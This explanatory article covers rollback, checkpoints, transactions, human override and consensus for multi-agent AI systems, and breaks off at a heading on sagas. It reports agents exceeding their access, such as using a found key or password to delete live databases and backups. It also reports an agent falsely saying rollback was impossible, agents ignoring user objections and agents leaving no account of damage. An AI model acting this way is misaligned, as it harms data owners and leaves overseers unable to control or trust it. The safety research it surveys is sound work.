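# Rollback, human override and consensus as safety nets for multi-agent AI systems

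## What goes wrong among several agents, and what a safety net must do

Rollback, human override and consensus are ways to limit the damage when AI agents that work together go wrong. Rollback returns a system to an earlier state after a failure. Human override lets a person stop, block, correct or replace an agent's actions. A consensus protocol is a set of rules that lets several parties agree on one value even if some of them fail. A system can use one to hold back an action until enough agents agree on it. All three are older than AI agents. Databases have undone failed transactions for decades, and factory machines have had stop buttons for even longer.

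Agents need such safety nets because they change things. A chatbot that gets a sum wrong only displays a wrong number, but an agent that makes the same mistake may pay out money, and a second agent may write to the customer to confirm the payment.

### Agents, orchestrators and side effects

An agent here means a large language model run in a loop. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study by the Australian research body Gradient Institute, breaks the loop into three steps. The model plans how to make progress on its task, acts through its tools, and observes the outcome, then starts again. Software around the model, which the study calls the harness, turns the model's text into actions and the results back into text.

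Suppose the model writes a tool call, a line requesting a $40 refund on a certain order. The harness passes it to a payment service, which moves the money and returns a confirmation for the model to read. The payment is a side effect, a change outside the agent's own text, so wiping the agent's memory does not bring the money back. The loop also lets an agent try one route, see it fail and try another. People want agents for this flexibility, but it also means nobody can list beforehand everything an agent might do.

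A multi-agent system has at least two agents that can affect each other's actions or knowledge. The link may be a message, a structured request or a file that both can open. In one common layout, an orchestrator splits a task into pieces, gives each piece to a sub-agent and combines the results. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* that sub-agents generally see only their own piece, so when the orchestrator splits the task badly, no agent further down has the information to object.

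In the industry consultations behind the 2026 study, Reid and colleagues found that most firms with several agents had not deliberately connected them. The main exception was coding tools, which start worker agents to handle sub-tasks in parallel. But agents also interact without anyone planning it, through a shared calendar or codebase.

### One wrong price

In an invented example, an online shop runs four agents. A planner, called the orchestrator, directs a price agent, a refund agent and a mail agent. The shop promises to refund customers the difference if a price falls within thirty days of purchase.

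One morning the price agent misreads a supplier's file and enters $19 for a lamp that costs $59. The planner finds 1,200 customers who paid $59 in the past month and passes the list on. The refund agent pays each of them $40, and the mail agent emails them about the refund. At two customers a second, the run takes ten minutes. By the time an employee looks, the shop has paid out $48,000 and sent 1,200 emails.

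Only the price agent made a mistake. The planner, the refund agent and the mail agent followed their instructions correctly, using a number that looked like any other price. Testing each of those three separately would probably have turned up nothing wrong, which is why Gradient Institute stresses in both studies that a collection of safe agents is not necessarily safe.

### How errors travel

The shop's problem is what Reid and colleagues call a cascading reliability failure. In their own example, also invented, a forecasting agent at a manufacturer misreads "10.5K units" on a chart as "105K". A purchasing agent then orders rush materials for 105,000 units, a planning agent rearranges the factory, and a logistics agent books a fleet of trucks. A human buyer would probably have questioned a tenfold jump. Language models tend to treat input from upstream as a valid starting point, so each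 step commits more money based on the same misreading.

Reid and colleagues cite a study by Barrak of a pipeline with a planner, an executor and a critic, in which a flawed plan at the first step was the largest single predictor of failure. The later agents corrected only a small fraction of upstream errors, even though one of them was a critic. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) also report in the second *International AI Safety Report* that leading systems still struggled to recover from basic errors in longer workflows in February 2026. Newer models may do better at this, but a safety net should not depend on it.

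Multi-agent systems can fail even when no agent is faulty. In another of the 2025 study's invented examples, an agent that manages a power grid correctly reports that a substation is "stable", meaning that it is no longer about to fail. An agent that writes public announcements takes "stable" to mean "repaired" and tells residents to resume normal use. They do, and the substation goes down again. Reid and colleagues cite one empirical study that attributed roughly one in three failures of multi-agent systems to miscoordination, a broad category that also includes withholding information and failing to ask for clarification. Such failures make a rollback harder to design because no obviously bad output marks the point where things went wrong.

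Agents can also confirm one another's mistakes, and do so more easily when they share a model. One example comes from the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a chat and a file system. In mid-2025, four of them were organising an event when, according to Reid and colleagues, OpenAI's o3 referred to a nonexistent contact list of 93 people. When o3 asked Claude Sonnet to look for the list, Sonnet created an empty file with a suitable name. Every agent that later found the file treated it as proof that the list existed. The four agents searched for four days, each spending more than eight hours on it, before a person stopped them.

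People kept telling the agents in the chat that there was no list, but this changed nothing. A message to an agent is just another input that the model may or may not act on, whereas an override has to work regardless of how the model interprets it. Resetting a single agent would not have been enough either, because the empty file would still have been in the shared folder and could have misled it again.

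### Scattered records and lost time

With one agent, working out what happened after a failure means reading one log. In the shop, the refund agent's log shows 1,200 correctly executed refunds, the mail agent's log shows 1,200 delivered emails, and the price agent's log shows a single unremarkable price change. Someone can find the fault only by comparing the three logs and knowing what the lamp should cost.

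Reid and colleagues distinguish three ways this search for a cause can fail. The record may have gaps, it may be complete but so long that the decisive step is hard to find, or there may be no decisive step because the harm came from many actions that were each reasonable. Better logging helps with gaps and long records but does little when no single step was decisive. Finding the cause matters for repair as well as blame, because some customers were owed refunds that morning, and the shop cannot take back the wrong payments until it can tell them apart from the right ones.

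Speed is another problem. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a study that sorts incidents by what went wrong between people and agents, counts 38 in which an agent carried an error into its later actions. In some incidents, the agent finished a consequential action before anyone could reasonably have reacted. In 17, the user tried to intervene and the objection reached the agent, but the agent carried on. These counts show that a pattern exists but are little guide to how often it occurs, since firms discover many failures internally and never publish them.

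The Australian sources differ on whether any of these failures are new. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2026), which commissioned the later Gradient Institute study, writes in its summary of *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* that none of the failure modes is entirely new, but that agents make them happen faster and on a larger scale, with fewer chances for people to catch them. Reid and colleagues hold that some are new, for instance when one flaw repeats identically across every copy of an agent. The department's point about speed and scale matters more for a safety net. A human clerk who misread the lamp's price might have issued a dozen refunds in a morning, and a colleague would have had time to ask about it.

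### Four jobs

A safety net for the shop has to do four things, and it is easy to assume that a tool that does one of them does them all. It must detect that $19 is wrong. It must stop the run, so that refund 601 does not follow refund 600. It must repair the damage by correcting the price, recovering what money it can and writing to the customers again. It must also determine what may proceed, so that the next batch of refunds is checked before it goes out.

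| Job | Rollback | Human override | Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing the fault | No | No | No |
| Stopping it | No | Yes | No; it can only hold back actions that still await a vote |
| Repairing the damage | Yes, for records the shop controls | Partly; a person can order or make corrections | No |
| Deciding what may proceed | No | Yes, if approval comes before the action | Yes |

The row of noes at the top needs explaining, because each mechanism can look as if it detects faults.

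Rollback depends on checkpoints, which are saved copies of the system's state. A checkpoint doesn't record whether that state was correct. If the price agent entered the wrong price, $19, at 9:00 and the latest checkpoint dates from 9:05, restoring it brings back the wrong price. Somebody therefore has to know that there was a fault and roughly when it began.

The gap is plainer with human override, because a stop button does nothing until a person presses it, and a person who doesn't know about a fault has no reason to. People notice faults only when something shows them the evidence while they still have the attention to read it.

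Of the three safety nets, consensus is the easiest to mistake for a way to detect errors. Suppose the planner, the refund agent and the mail agent must all approve a batch of refunds. Each looks up the lamp in the same price table and finds $19, so the batch passes by three votes to none even if that price is wrong. A split vote would be a useful warning, but it requires at least one voter to check something else, such as the supplier's original file.

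Detecting errors therefore needs its own mechanisms. Reid and colleagues suggest checking each handoff between agents, using either fixed rules on format and range or a separate model that flags implausible outputs. They also suggest checking the final result against the user's original request and logging the whole chain of actions. In the shop, a rule that holds any price that has dropped by more than half would have caught the lamp's price before it reached the planner. The same rule would interrupt a real clearance sale, and it would let through a lamp wrongly priced at $49.

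They group some of these jobs together by defining a recovery control as one that acts on a failure already underway, "detecting it and limiting the resulting consequence". That is a sensible category for risk managers, but it can hide that detecting and limiting are usually done by different pieces of software, and that the limiting software does nothing if there is no software to detect the failure.

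### How far the net reaches

What a safety net can achieve depends on who controls the agents. Reid and colleagues sort deployments into three tiers by the minimum common governance that binds the agents involved, regardless of how capable those agents are.

Singular governance is the tier at which one organisation runs every agent, as the shop does. The shop can pause all four agents, restore its own price table and make any action wait for a vote or an employee's approval, if it built these functions before it needed them. It cannot roll back refunds that have reached customers' accounts or emails that have reached their inboxes. A system can also leave this tier without its owner noticing. For example, if a customer uses an AI browser to deal with the shop, an agent that the shop does not govern has joined the system.

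Federated governance covers several organisations that deploy agents under agreed rules, as in a marketplace. Suppose the shop's planner mistakes the cheap lamp for a bestseller and orders 1,200 more from a supplier's agent. The shop can delete the order from its own records, but the supplier has already shipped. Once an action commits another organisation, the organisation that started it cannot reverse it alone. It has to rely on goodwill, the contract or the courts, which all work at human speed or slower. The shop cannot halt the supplier's agents either, and by default the two firms' logs are not linked. The parties must negotiate any safety net at this tier beforehand, for example a clearance period during which either side can withdraw from a deal, or a platform that suspends trading when agents behave oddly.

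In open environments, agents deal with unknown counterparties over public infrastructure, and no common authority can order a general halt or rollback. Reid and colleagues note that the components of such a mechanism exist elsewhere. Stock exchanges have circuit breakers that suspend trading, and software registries can withdraw a bad release. No standards body has brought the operators together to combine these components for agents, and it is unclear what legal protection an operator would have if it triggered a halt that interrupted everyone's business. A vote also means little when one party can register any number of voters. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, security researchers could identify only about 17,000 human owners behind more than 1.5 million agents, or nearly ninety agents per person.

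An organisation in an open environment still controls its own agents, and Reid and colleagues recommend hard limits on how fast those agents act and how much they consume. A limit of fifty refunds an hour would have kept the shop's first-hour loss to $2,000. It would have worked equally well at any tier, because it does not require cooperation from the customers, the bank or the supplier.

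## Restoring a saved state

A system can return only to a state it has saved. For an agent such as the shop's price agent, that state is in four places. Its working files are in a folder. The programs it has started hold data in memory, such as a half-finished import of a supplier's list. The price table is in a database. The agent's context, the text the model reads before each step, contains its instructions, earlier decisions and the results of its tool calls.

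Each place that holds state needs its own method of saving and restoring it. Software can track every change to the folder and later reverse it. Tools such as CRIU write a running program's memory to disk and restart the program from there. Databases offer backups and a log of the changes made since the last one. The context is the easiest part to store because it is only text.

The four copies also have to match. If the shop restores the price table but not the agent's context, the context still records the price update, so the agent moves on to its next job. If the shop restores only the context, the agent starts again with no record of the changes already in place.

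*AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured how a mismatch between an agent's context and its files affects performance. Its recovery system saves the context and the working folder together at every decision the model makes. On a set of long engineering tasks, an agent running on GPT-5.4 finished 62.2% without the system and 87.8% with it. Restoring the context but not the files lowered the rate to 43.9%, well below the rate with no rollback. Restoring the files but not the context gave 65.9%.

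### Save, isolate, check, commit

Saving makes a mistake reversible. Many designs go further and keep the agent's changes away from the real system until something has checked them. In the shop, the cycle would run like this:

1. At 8:59 the system saves the price table and the price agent's files, running programs and context.
2. The price agent works on a copy of the table. It can read its own changes and build on them, but the planner and the refund agent still see the old prices.
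3. Software, another model or an employee checks the copy, for example with the rule that holds steep price drops.
4. If the copy passes, the system commits it, which means that the changes go into the real table. If it fails, the system discards the copy, and the real table never changed.

Databases have long grouped changes in this way into units called transactions. A transaction should have four properties, known as ACID: atomicity, consistency, isolation and durability. Sun, Wang and Li (2026), in *Agentic Transaction*, rework all four for agents, whose work makes each property somewhat harder to maintain.

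Atomicity means that either all the changes in a transaction take effect or none do. If the shop's database crashes halfway through repricing 500 products, it restarts with all 500 old prices. An agent's task may run for hours and call outside services that have no undo function, so not everything it does can be atomic. Sun and colleagues therefore weaken the requirement so that recoverable changes are rolled back and the rest need compensation, a new action that offsets the old one, such as a refund for a wrong charge.

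Consistency means that a transaction leaves the data in a valid state. A database enforces this with fixed rules, such as requiring a price to be positive. A wrong price of $19 would still pass that rule. Agents often make mistakes of meaning like this, which fixed rules don't cover. Sun and colleagues therefore ask that the result also fit the task and the available evidence, which is much harder to check.

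Isolation prevents concurrent transactions from reading each other's unfinished work. A database can guarantee this because every read and write passes through it. But agents also influence each other through messages, shared notes and half-finished files. They often discover what they need only as they work, so nobody can reserve the right resources in advance.

Durability means that a committed change survives a crash. An agent's database entries survive this way, but the reasons for those entries are easier to lose because they are scattered across a conversation, tool results, files and outside services. Running the same steps again may not reproduce the reasons, since the model or its instructions may have changed.

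For the shop, consistency is the weak point. A transaction that enters $19 for the lamp can be perfectly atomic, isolated and durable.

### Three systems compared

AgentRewind applies these ideas differently from ACID-Agent, the system Sun and colleagues built. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) presents a third design of the same name.

| | Cordon | AgentRewind | ACID-Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
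| What it saves | File changes in a private copy, and outgoing actions in a queue | The agent's context and its working folder | Every version of the files, and a memory of the steps that passed a check |
| When changes become final | After a check of the task as a whole | Immediately, but the agent can go back later | After each short cycle of work that passes a check |
| What its authors measured | Risky actions stopped, rollback speed, task time | Tasks completed | Quality of data analysis |

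Cordon is the closest to a database transaction. It sits between the agent and its tools, writes file changes to a private copy, and holds messages, payments and other outgoing actions in a queue that Chen and colleagues call an outbox. It also tracks which result fed into which later step, then checks everything together and either releases the changes and queued actions or drops them all.

Checking the whole task catches problems that no single step reveals. In one example from Chen and colleagues, an agent reads system logs that contain a secret key, summarises them and posts the summary in a team chat. Each step is routine, but together they may leak the key. The researchers built 45 workflows with hidden risks, and an unprotected agent carried out the forbidden action in all of them. Imitations of existing defences stopped 14 beforehand, and Cordon stopped all 45. Because the workflows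 were designed around the kinds of risk that Cordon checks for, the perfect score is mostly evidence that the software works as designed.

In the shop, 1,200 refunds would have waited in the outbox with the price change that caused them, and discarding them would have cost nothing. But Cordon would have held them back only if one of its rules had flagged a $19 lamp.

In 15 trials of five scripted failures, with no model involved, Cordon's rollback step took a median of 4.17 milliseconds. The whole process, from the failed step to a test that work could resume, took 179 milliseconds, compared with about 100 for two standard commands in Git, a version-control tool. But Cordon left no file differences and work resumed in all 15 trials, while the Git commands left a median of 73 differences and work could not resume in any trial. Complete restoration matters more than speed because people usually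 need minutes to notice a fault.

Excluding the wait for approval, tasks took 24.6 to 27.9% less time with Cordon than with no protection. With the wait included, they took 22.7% longer if the approver accepted everything, 21.8% longer with mixed decisions, and 7.5% less time if the approver rejected every risky action. Agents also used 23.6 to 28.4% fewer tokens, the units of text that a model processes. Chen and colleagues attribute these reductions to Cordon stopping risky runs early. All 45 workflows were risky, so ordinary work may not show the same reductions. On small samples of ordinary tasks, agents did about as well with Cordon as without it.

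AgentRewind lets an agent that gets stuck pick an earlier checkpoint and continue from there. It has no commit stage, and the agent changes its real working folder as it goes. Returning to a checkpoint can work better than repairing the damage, as in one test task where an agent had to fix a software library and then list a set of image files. Six of the files were deliberately broken and had to stay that way, but the agent ran the listing program with a wrong setting, and the program overwrote them with valid images. An agent without AgentRewind tried to recreate the broken files but could not reproduce their exact contents. With AgentRewind, the agent went back to the moment before the listing, kept its repairs to the library and ran the program again with the right setting.

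Restoring a saved state can also rescue a run that has already failed. Zhuang and colleagues had the agent continue 50 stuck runs, each with and without AgentRewind. The agent recovered in 30% of cases with AgentRewind and 8% without it. The benefit was largest on long tasks. On another benchmark, Terminal-Bench 2.0, success rose only from 78.7% to 83.1%.

These tests made the agent's task easier because a checking program identified which requirement it had missed after each attempt. The price agent in the shop would have had no sign that it had made a mistake. AgentRewind also restores only the working folder, so it does not undo anything the agent has sent to an outside service.

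ACID-Agent commits in smaller steps. Each time, the agent explores the data, runs some code and checks the result. If the check fails, the system leaves the attempt out of the agent's memory and the committed files, and the agent tries again. The check relies partly on a measure of confidence. For an output of *n* tokens to which a model assigns the probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, it is

confidence = exp[(log *p*₁ + … + log *p*ₙ) / *n*]

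The confidence is the geometric mean of the probabilities. A small model calculates it for the important parts of the agent's code, once with the evidence from the exploration stage and once without. If the evidence hardly changes the confidence, the code is probably not based on that evidence, and the agent has to try again. The method would probably have missed the shop's error because the evidence is the agent's own summary of what it found. If the price agent had already written $19 in its summary, the summary would support the wrong price.

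On KramaBench, a benchmark of 104 data-analysis tasks, ACID-Agent scored 74.6% and the coding agent Claude Code scored 64.0%, both using the same Qwen model. With a stronger model, GLM-5.2, the scores were closer, at 77.4% and 74.2%, and ACID-Agent cost about five times as much per task. In one subject area, the score fell from 90.0% to 78.3% when Sun and colleagues let failed attempts affect the shared files and memory. This supports isolating failures, though they did not test whether the system could undo damage to a live database.

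None of the three experiments tests several agents changing the same data at once. For this case, Sun and colleagues suggest giving agents with unrelated jobs separate resources. Agents that build something together would work on their own versions and merge them regularly. Agents that try rival solutions would each get a closed environment, and the system would keep the best result.

### What the agent should remember

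A perfect restore returns the agent to the same files and text, with no sign that the last attempt failed, so the agent may well repeat its mistake. AgentRewind therefore adds a short summary of the failed attempt to the restored context. Without that summary, the success rate was 51.2%, lower than with no rollback at all.

Keeping the full record of the attempt causes a different problem, because restoring the saved state makes much of that record false. For example, a note that "the lamp's price has been updated" is no longer true. In *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection*, Yu, Yao and colleagues (2026) address this with rollback-induced reflection, which keeps information that stays true in a memory outside the checkpoints. This memory holds the goal, facts about how the environment works, what earlier attempts achieved and why the last one failed. It leaves out the agent's current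 situation, which the restored checkpoint supplies.

The method also chooses how far to go back. If *i* numbers the checkpoints in order, the ideal restore point is

*r** = the largest *i* for which restoring checkpoint *i* removes the cause of the failure

Restoring a checkpoint saved after the problem began would bring the problem back, while going back further than necessary would discard good work. A language model diagnoses the failure and chooses the checkpoint that avoids it, so a wrong diagnosis can send the agent back to the wrong checkpoint.

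Yu and colleagues tested the method on ScienceWorld, a simulated laboratory, with the model DeepSeek-V3. A basic agent with no recovery method completed 67.89% of tasks. Adding rollback alone raised this to 69.37%, notes alone to 70.48%, and both together to 76.75%. Across three models and three benchmarks, the method had the highest success rate in eight of nine combinations. The exception was one model on GAIA, a test of general tool use, where a method that only takes notes reached 52.63% and theirs reached 50.66%. The researchers think a limit of 24 steps left the agent too little time to benefit from going back.

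Rollback can also lower an agent's score. An older method that rolled back about three times per task scored 53.51% on ScienceWorld with DeepSeek-V3, far below the agent with no recovery. Rollback-induced reflection rolled back less than once per task on average.

The useful note for the price agent would be that it misread the supplier's file and that $19 is wrong. The shop's employees need the full log of the failed attempt, stored where a rollback does not erase it.

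### How much a database can get back

These experiments mostly concern files, but the shop's prices are in a database. Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026), in *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, tested what data survives such a mistake. They preregistered their hypotheses and decision rules in October 2026, before running the study, and sent the draft to the database vendors in November. They filled each database with an invented shop's customers, orders and payments and marked every fiftieth record as protected. They counted a loss as permanent if protected records were still missing or wrong after the database's own recovery functions had run.

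One part of the study used no AI. The researchers wrote a script that made 22 mistakes in four widely used databases, such as deleting a table, changing every row instead of one, or running a clean-up meant for test data on the real data. They tested five levels of protection: full access, the minimal rights that vendors recommend, a weak filter for dangerous commands, a strong filter, and minimal rights combined with a filter. They also compared databases that had no preparation with ones that had the vendor's minimum backup.

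With full access and no backup, 17 of 21 applicable mistakes caused permanent data loss in PostgreSQL, as did 18 of 21 in both MySQL and MariaDB and 15 of 17 in SQLite. With the minimum backup, none did in any of the four systems. On every system except SQLite, the backup included a log for replaying later changes up to the moment before the mistake.

This is encouraging for anyone with a backup, but the test was easy. The researchers made the backup right after filling the database, and no ordinary business took place before the mistake. The result shows that the vendors' instructions work, but it is weaker evidence of how much data a busy shop would recover. If a mistake had created a new administrator account in MySQL or MariaDB, the account also remained after the restore.

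The four databases behaved almost identically without a backup. Kaya and colleagues had predicted that at least 30% of the mistakes would have different results on different databases, but only one did. When the script deleted a table inside a transaction and then cancelled the transaction, PostgreSQL and SQLite restored the table. MySQL and MariaDB commit automatically before such a deletion, so the table stayed deleted. Anyone who relies on transactions to contain an agent has to know which commands a transaction can undo.

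Limited rights prevented every deletion of a whole table, but only a quarter of the mass deletions of rows and none of the mass updates. An agent that maintains prices needs the right to change them, so limited rights would not have stopped the shop's price agent from entering $19. The strong filter stopped half of the mass deletions and all the mass updates, although the same people had written the filter and the mistakes in the same week. Neither protection stopped the clean-up that ran on the wrong data.

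In the other part of the study, small AI models worked on nine databases for which the researchers had prepared no backups. Their tasks contained hazards, such as an order to free up disk space quickly. The table gives the share of trials that ended in permanent loss. Each combination of database and setting had about 432 trials.

| Database | Any protected records, full access | Any protected records, minimal rights | Originals only, full access | Originals only, minimal rights |
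|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cassandra | 0% | 0.2% | 0% | 0.2% |
| ClickHouse | 3.9% | 3.7% | 3.9% | 3.5% |
| MongoDB | 6.9% | 0.2% | 1.2% | 0.2% |
| OpenSearch | 10.9% | 3.7% | 3.2% | 3.0% |
| Kafka | 11.3% | 0% | 3.2% | 0% |
| Valkey | 13.2% | 0.2% | 11.1% | 0% |
| PostgreSQL | 13.7% | 5.1% | 4.9% | 4.9% |
| MySQL | 15.3% | 6.9% | 7.2% | 6.7% |
| SQLite | 15.5% | not applicable | about 6% | not applicable |

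Cassandra did so well because it automatically takes a snapshot before anyone empties or deletes a table. ClickHouse keeps a deleted table for eight minutes. The researchers tried to recover the data within seconds, in a test they added after seeing the first results. A shop that noticed the deletion half an hour later would have been too late to recover the table from ClickHouse.

The columns for originals matter because many of the losses were less serious than they sound. In 215 of the 392 losses under full access, the agent deleted only a backup copy of the orders table. In 154 of these cases, it was following an instruction to remove everything not on a list, and the list didn't include the copy. In the other 61, it deleted the copy to free up space.

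Giving agents minimal rights protected the backup copy in PostgreSQL and MySQL but barely reduced the loss of originals. Agents that could not empty a table deleted its rows instead in 6 of 36 comparable trials in PostgreSQL and 8 of 36 in MySQL.

The percentages are a poor guide to what a leading model would do, because the models had between 4 and 35 billion parameters and ran on a single laptop. The ranking of the databases is also uncertain, because each was tested on only about a dozen distinct tasks and Valkey's result partly reflects how the researchers arranged the data. The choice of model mattered as much as the choice of database, and losses under full access ranged from 3.0% to 16.8% depending on the model. Only three of the seven preregistered hypotheses met their decision rules.

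Kaya and colleagues also build a database tool, LibreDB Studio, and their team sells a related product. They disclosed this and published their code and records, but nobody outside the team has validated the scoring. The recovery results from the scripted part are the most reliable because they do not depend on any model and others can repeat them.

In 149 of the 739 AI trials in which an agent did damage (about one in five), the agent left no usable account of what it had done, usually because it ran out of steps before reporting. To plan repairs, the shop should therefore compare its tables from before and after the incident rather than rely on the agent's report.

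### Three deleted databases

Real incidents have tested these safeguards less gently. Kaya and colleagues retell three of them from posts by the people involved.

In July 2025, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software companies, was building an application with an agent from the company Replit. He had declared a freeze, during which nobody may change the code. The agent deleted the application's live database anyway and then told him that a rollback was impossible, but Replit's rollback function restored the data.

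The best-documented case is the loss of the DataTalks.Club database in February 2026. Alexey Grigorev, who runs the course platform, described it in *How I Dropped Our Production Database*. He was using the coding agent Claude Code to move another of his websites to AWS, Amazon's cloud service. According to Tom's Hardware, Claude advised him against running both sites on the same infrastructure, but he did not think separate setups were worth the trouble and cost.

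Grigorev managed the servers with Terraform, a tool that can build or delete an entire setup with one command. Terraform keeps a file that lists what exists. Fortune (2026) traced the failure to a setup mistake on a new laptop, which left the software unable to distinguish live systems from duplicates that were safe to delete. The agent ran the delete command with an outdated version of the file and deleted the live database, which held years of course data, along with its automatic snapshots. Kaya and colleagues report that the data was restored a day later because AWS support still had a snapshot. Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, which introduces an interview with Grigorev, attributes the loss to a series of small decisions that each sounded reasonable.

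In April 2026, an agent at PocketOS was working on a test system when its login details failed. It found an access key in an unrelated file. The key had far too many rights, and the agent used it to delete the storage volume that held the live database. The backups were on the same volume, so they were deleted too. The hosting provider, Railway, recovered the data from its own backups and later added a delay before deletions take effect.

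### Keeping copies out of reach

In all three cases, the data was recovered from something the agent could not touch. This suggests keeping copies out of the agent's reach, but three cases are weak evidence. Nobody writes an article when an agent deletes a database and a good backup survives right next to it, and a company that loses everything may prefer to keep quiet.

The experiment offers better support. In all 215 trials in which only the backup copy disappeared, the copy was in the same database as the originals, and the same agent had access to it. Cassandra's snapshots survived even though it keeps them on the same server, but the agents could send only database commands and could not run other programs there. An agent with broader access might have deleted the snapshots too.

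An agent's reach depends on what it can find as well as on what its owner gives it. Kaya and colleagues hid an administrator's password in one of the tables. Agents with minimal rights saw the password in 106 trials and used it in 24. Most did so after the database rejected a change the task required, much like the agent at PocketOS. In one trial, an agent used the password to delete the backup copy.

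A copy in a separate account is therefore safe only if the password for that account is not stored where agents work. A delay before deletion, like the one Railway added, gives some protection even when a password leaks. Owners should also make their own copies, because Grigorev and PocketOS were both lucky that their providers had kept one.

Kaya and colleagues tested backups only against scripted mistakes, so it is still unknown how well a properly separated backup holds up against a live agent. Separation also doesn't help if the copy is too old, if nobody has ever tried to restore it, or if it already contains the error.

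### Back to the lamp

Suppose the shop keeps a nightly backup and a log of all later changes in a separate account. An employee notices the lamp's wrong price at 9:30. The 3:00 backup has the right price, $59, but staff have changed 25 other prices since then. Restoring the whole table from the backup would erase those changes. Replaying the log up to 8:59 would keep the earlier changes but lose those from the last half hour.

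If only one row is wrong, the employee is better off restoring the backup to a spare database, looking up the lamp's old price and correcting that row by hand. A full restore makes sense when an agent has damaged so many rows that nobody can list them all.

The price table is now correct, but some of the agents' contexts are out of date. The planner's still contains the list of 1,200 customers, and the refund agent's still contains a price cut. Unless the shop restores these contexts too, one of the agents may act on the old information again. The price agent needs its note about the supplier's file, or it may enter $19 again the next morning.

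A rollback should leave some consequences in place. Anyone who bought the lamp between 9:00 and 9:30 paid $19, and the shop has to keep a record of those sales. The refunds and emails also stay as they were, because they are outside the shop's own records.

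## Undoing actions that others have already relied on

The shop can correct its own price table, but by 9:30 other parties have acted on the wrong price. Customers have received money and emails, and the planner has used the price to build a list of 1,200 names. In *A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions*, Korth, Levy and Silberschatz (1990) studied the same problem in databases. They call a transaction externalized once another transaction has read what it wrote. Restoring the old value is then not enough, because later work still depends on the value that was removed.

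Databases normally avoid this problem by isolating transactions from one another, which can make some transactions wait. If a database lets transactions read each other's unfinished changes, cancelling one means cancelling every transaction that read from it, then every transaction that read from those. Korth and colleagues point out that making others wait is unreasonable when a transaction runs for a long time, as an agent's task may.

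The shop can then either undo the later work as well, which is realistic only among its own agents, or leave that work in place and make up for the mistake with a new action.

### Rolling back several agents together

A rollback can spread between agents through their messages, much as it spreads through reads in a database. Brian Randell described this domino effect in *System Structure for Software Fault Tolerance* (1975), for programs that exchange messages but save checkpoints independently.

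Suppose that one day the price, refund and mail agents message each other directly:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 | All three agents save a checkpoint |
| 12:01 | Message 1, from the refund agent to the mail agent |
| 12:02 | Message 2, from the price agent to the refund agent |
| 12:03 | The mail agent saves a checkpoint |
| 12:04 | Message 3, from the mail agent to the price agent |
| 12:05 | The refund agent saves a checkpoint |
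| 12:06 | Message 4, from the refund agent to the mail agent |
| 12:07 | The price agent saves a checkpoint |
| 12:08 | Message 5, from the price agent to the refund agent |
| 12:09 | An employee finds a fault in the price agent's latest work |

After the rollback, no agent may remember a message that its sender has not yet sent. Otherwise the refund agent could act on a price that the price agent has no record of, while the price agent sends out a different one. Applying this rule gives the following steps:

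1. The price agent returns to 12:07, before it sent message 5.
2. The refund agent has received message 5, so it returns to 12:05, before it sent message 4.
3. The mail agent has received message 4, so it returns to 12:03, before it sent message 3.
4. The price agent's 12:07 checkpoint contains message 3, so it returns to 12:00, before it sent message 2.
5. The refund agent's 12:05 checkpoint contains message 2, so it returns to 12:00, before it sent message 1.
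6. The mail agent's 12:03 checkpoint contains message 1, so it also returns to 12:00.

The price agent needed to go back only two minutes, but all three agents have lost nine minutes of work. The three 12:00 checkpoints form the recovery line, which is the latest set of mutually consistent checkpoints, one per agent. The checkpoints in a recovery line can date from different times. Without message 1, for example, the mail agent could have gone back only to 12:03.

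*Distributed Snapshots* (1985), by K. Mani Chandy and Leslie Lamport, describes a way to take consistent checkpoints. The method assumes that no messages are lost and that messages from one agent to another arrive in the order they were sent. Any agent can start a snapshot. It saves its state and, before sending anything else, sends every other agent a marker, a special message that means "save now". Each of the other agents does the same as soon as it receives its first marker. After saving its state, each agent also records the messages it receives from every other agent until that agent's marker arrives.

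If the price agent starts a snapshot at 12:05 and the markers arrive within seconds, all three saved states include messages 1 to 3 and none includes message 4 or 5. When the employee finds the fault at 12:09, the agents go back four minutes to these states and the cascade never starts. This works because any message an agent sends after saving its state arrives after its marker, so the recipient saves its own state before reading the message.

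The extra copies preserve messages in transit. Suppose the refund agent sends message 4 just before a marker reaches it, and the mail agent has already saved its state. The refund agent's saved state then shows the message as sent, but the mail agent's does not show it as received. The copy lets the system deliver the message again after a rollback.

The harness would have to handle the markers, since a model might ignore them. Even then, a snapshot covers only agents whose operators take part, which leaves out the supplier and the customers. It also misses information that travels by another route, such as a file in a shared folder. The shop also has to keep several snapshots so that it can return to one from before the mistake.

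### A false entry in shared memory

Suppose the price agent also writes "lamp reduced to $19 for clearance" to a memory that all four agents share. The entry works like a message, except that an agent may read it weeks later and nobody knows who has read it unless software keeps track. The planner reads it and notes in a monthly summary that clearance lighting sells well. The mail agent reads the summary and drafts a lighting promotion. If an employee deletes the original entry, the summary and the promotion remain.

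Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Always-On Agents*, a survey of research on agents with lasting memory, argue that a deletion has to reach everything derived from the deleted entry, including summaries, cached instructions and the numerical representations that systems use to search text. They propose storing seven kinds of information with each entry besides its content. Two are essential for a repair: where the entry came from, including any entries it summarises, and a link to the decisions it influenced. Most memory systems explicitly store only the content.

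With both, the shop could trace the sources forward from the false entry to the summary and the promotion, and follow the links to the refunds. It would then delete or rewrite the derived entries and decide what to do about each action. The search may still find too much, because if a model wrote the summary from forty entries, the record lists all forty as sources, even if the lamp entry affected only one sentence. Discarding everything derived from the lamp entry could then spread deletions through the memory, just as the rollback spread through the agents.

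Few researchers have worked on such repairs. Of the 435 works that Ding and colleagues classified, 269 deal with retrieving stored information, 66 with forgetting it and 27 with any form of rollback. Those 27 cover three different things: correcting a stored fact, compensating for a half-finished task, and reversing an outside effect such as a payment. Ding and colleagues consider the last of these the rarest. They describe their collection as a map of the field rather than a complete count, but the gap would remain even if many works had been miscounted.

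### Sagas and compensation

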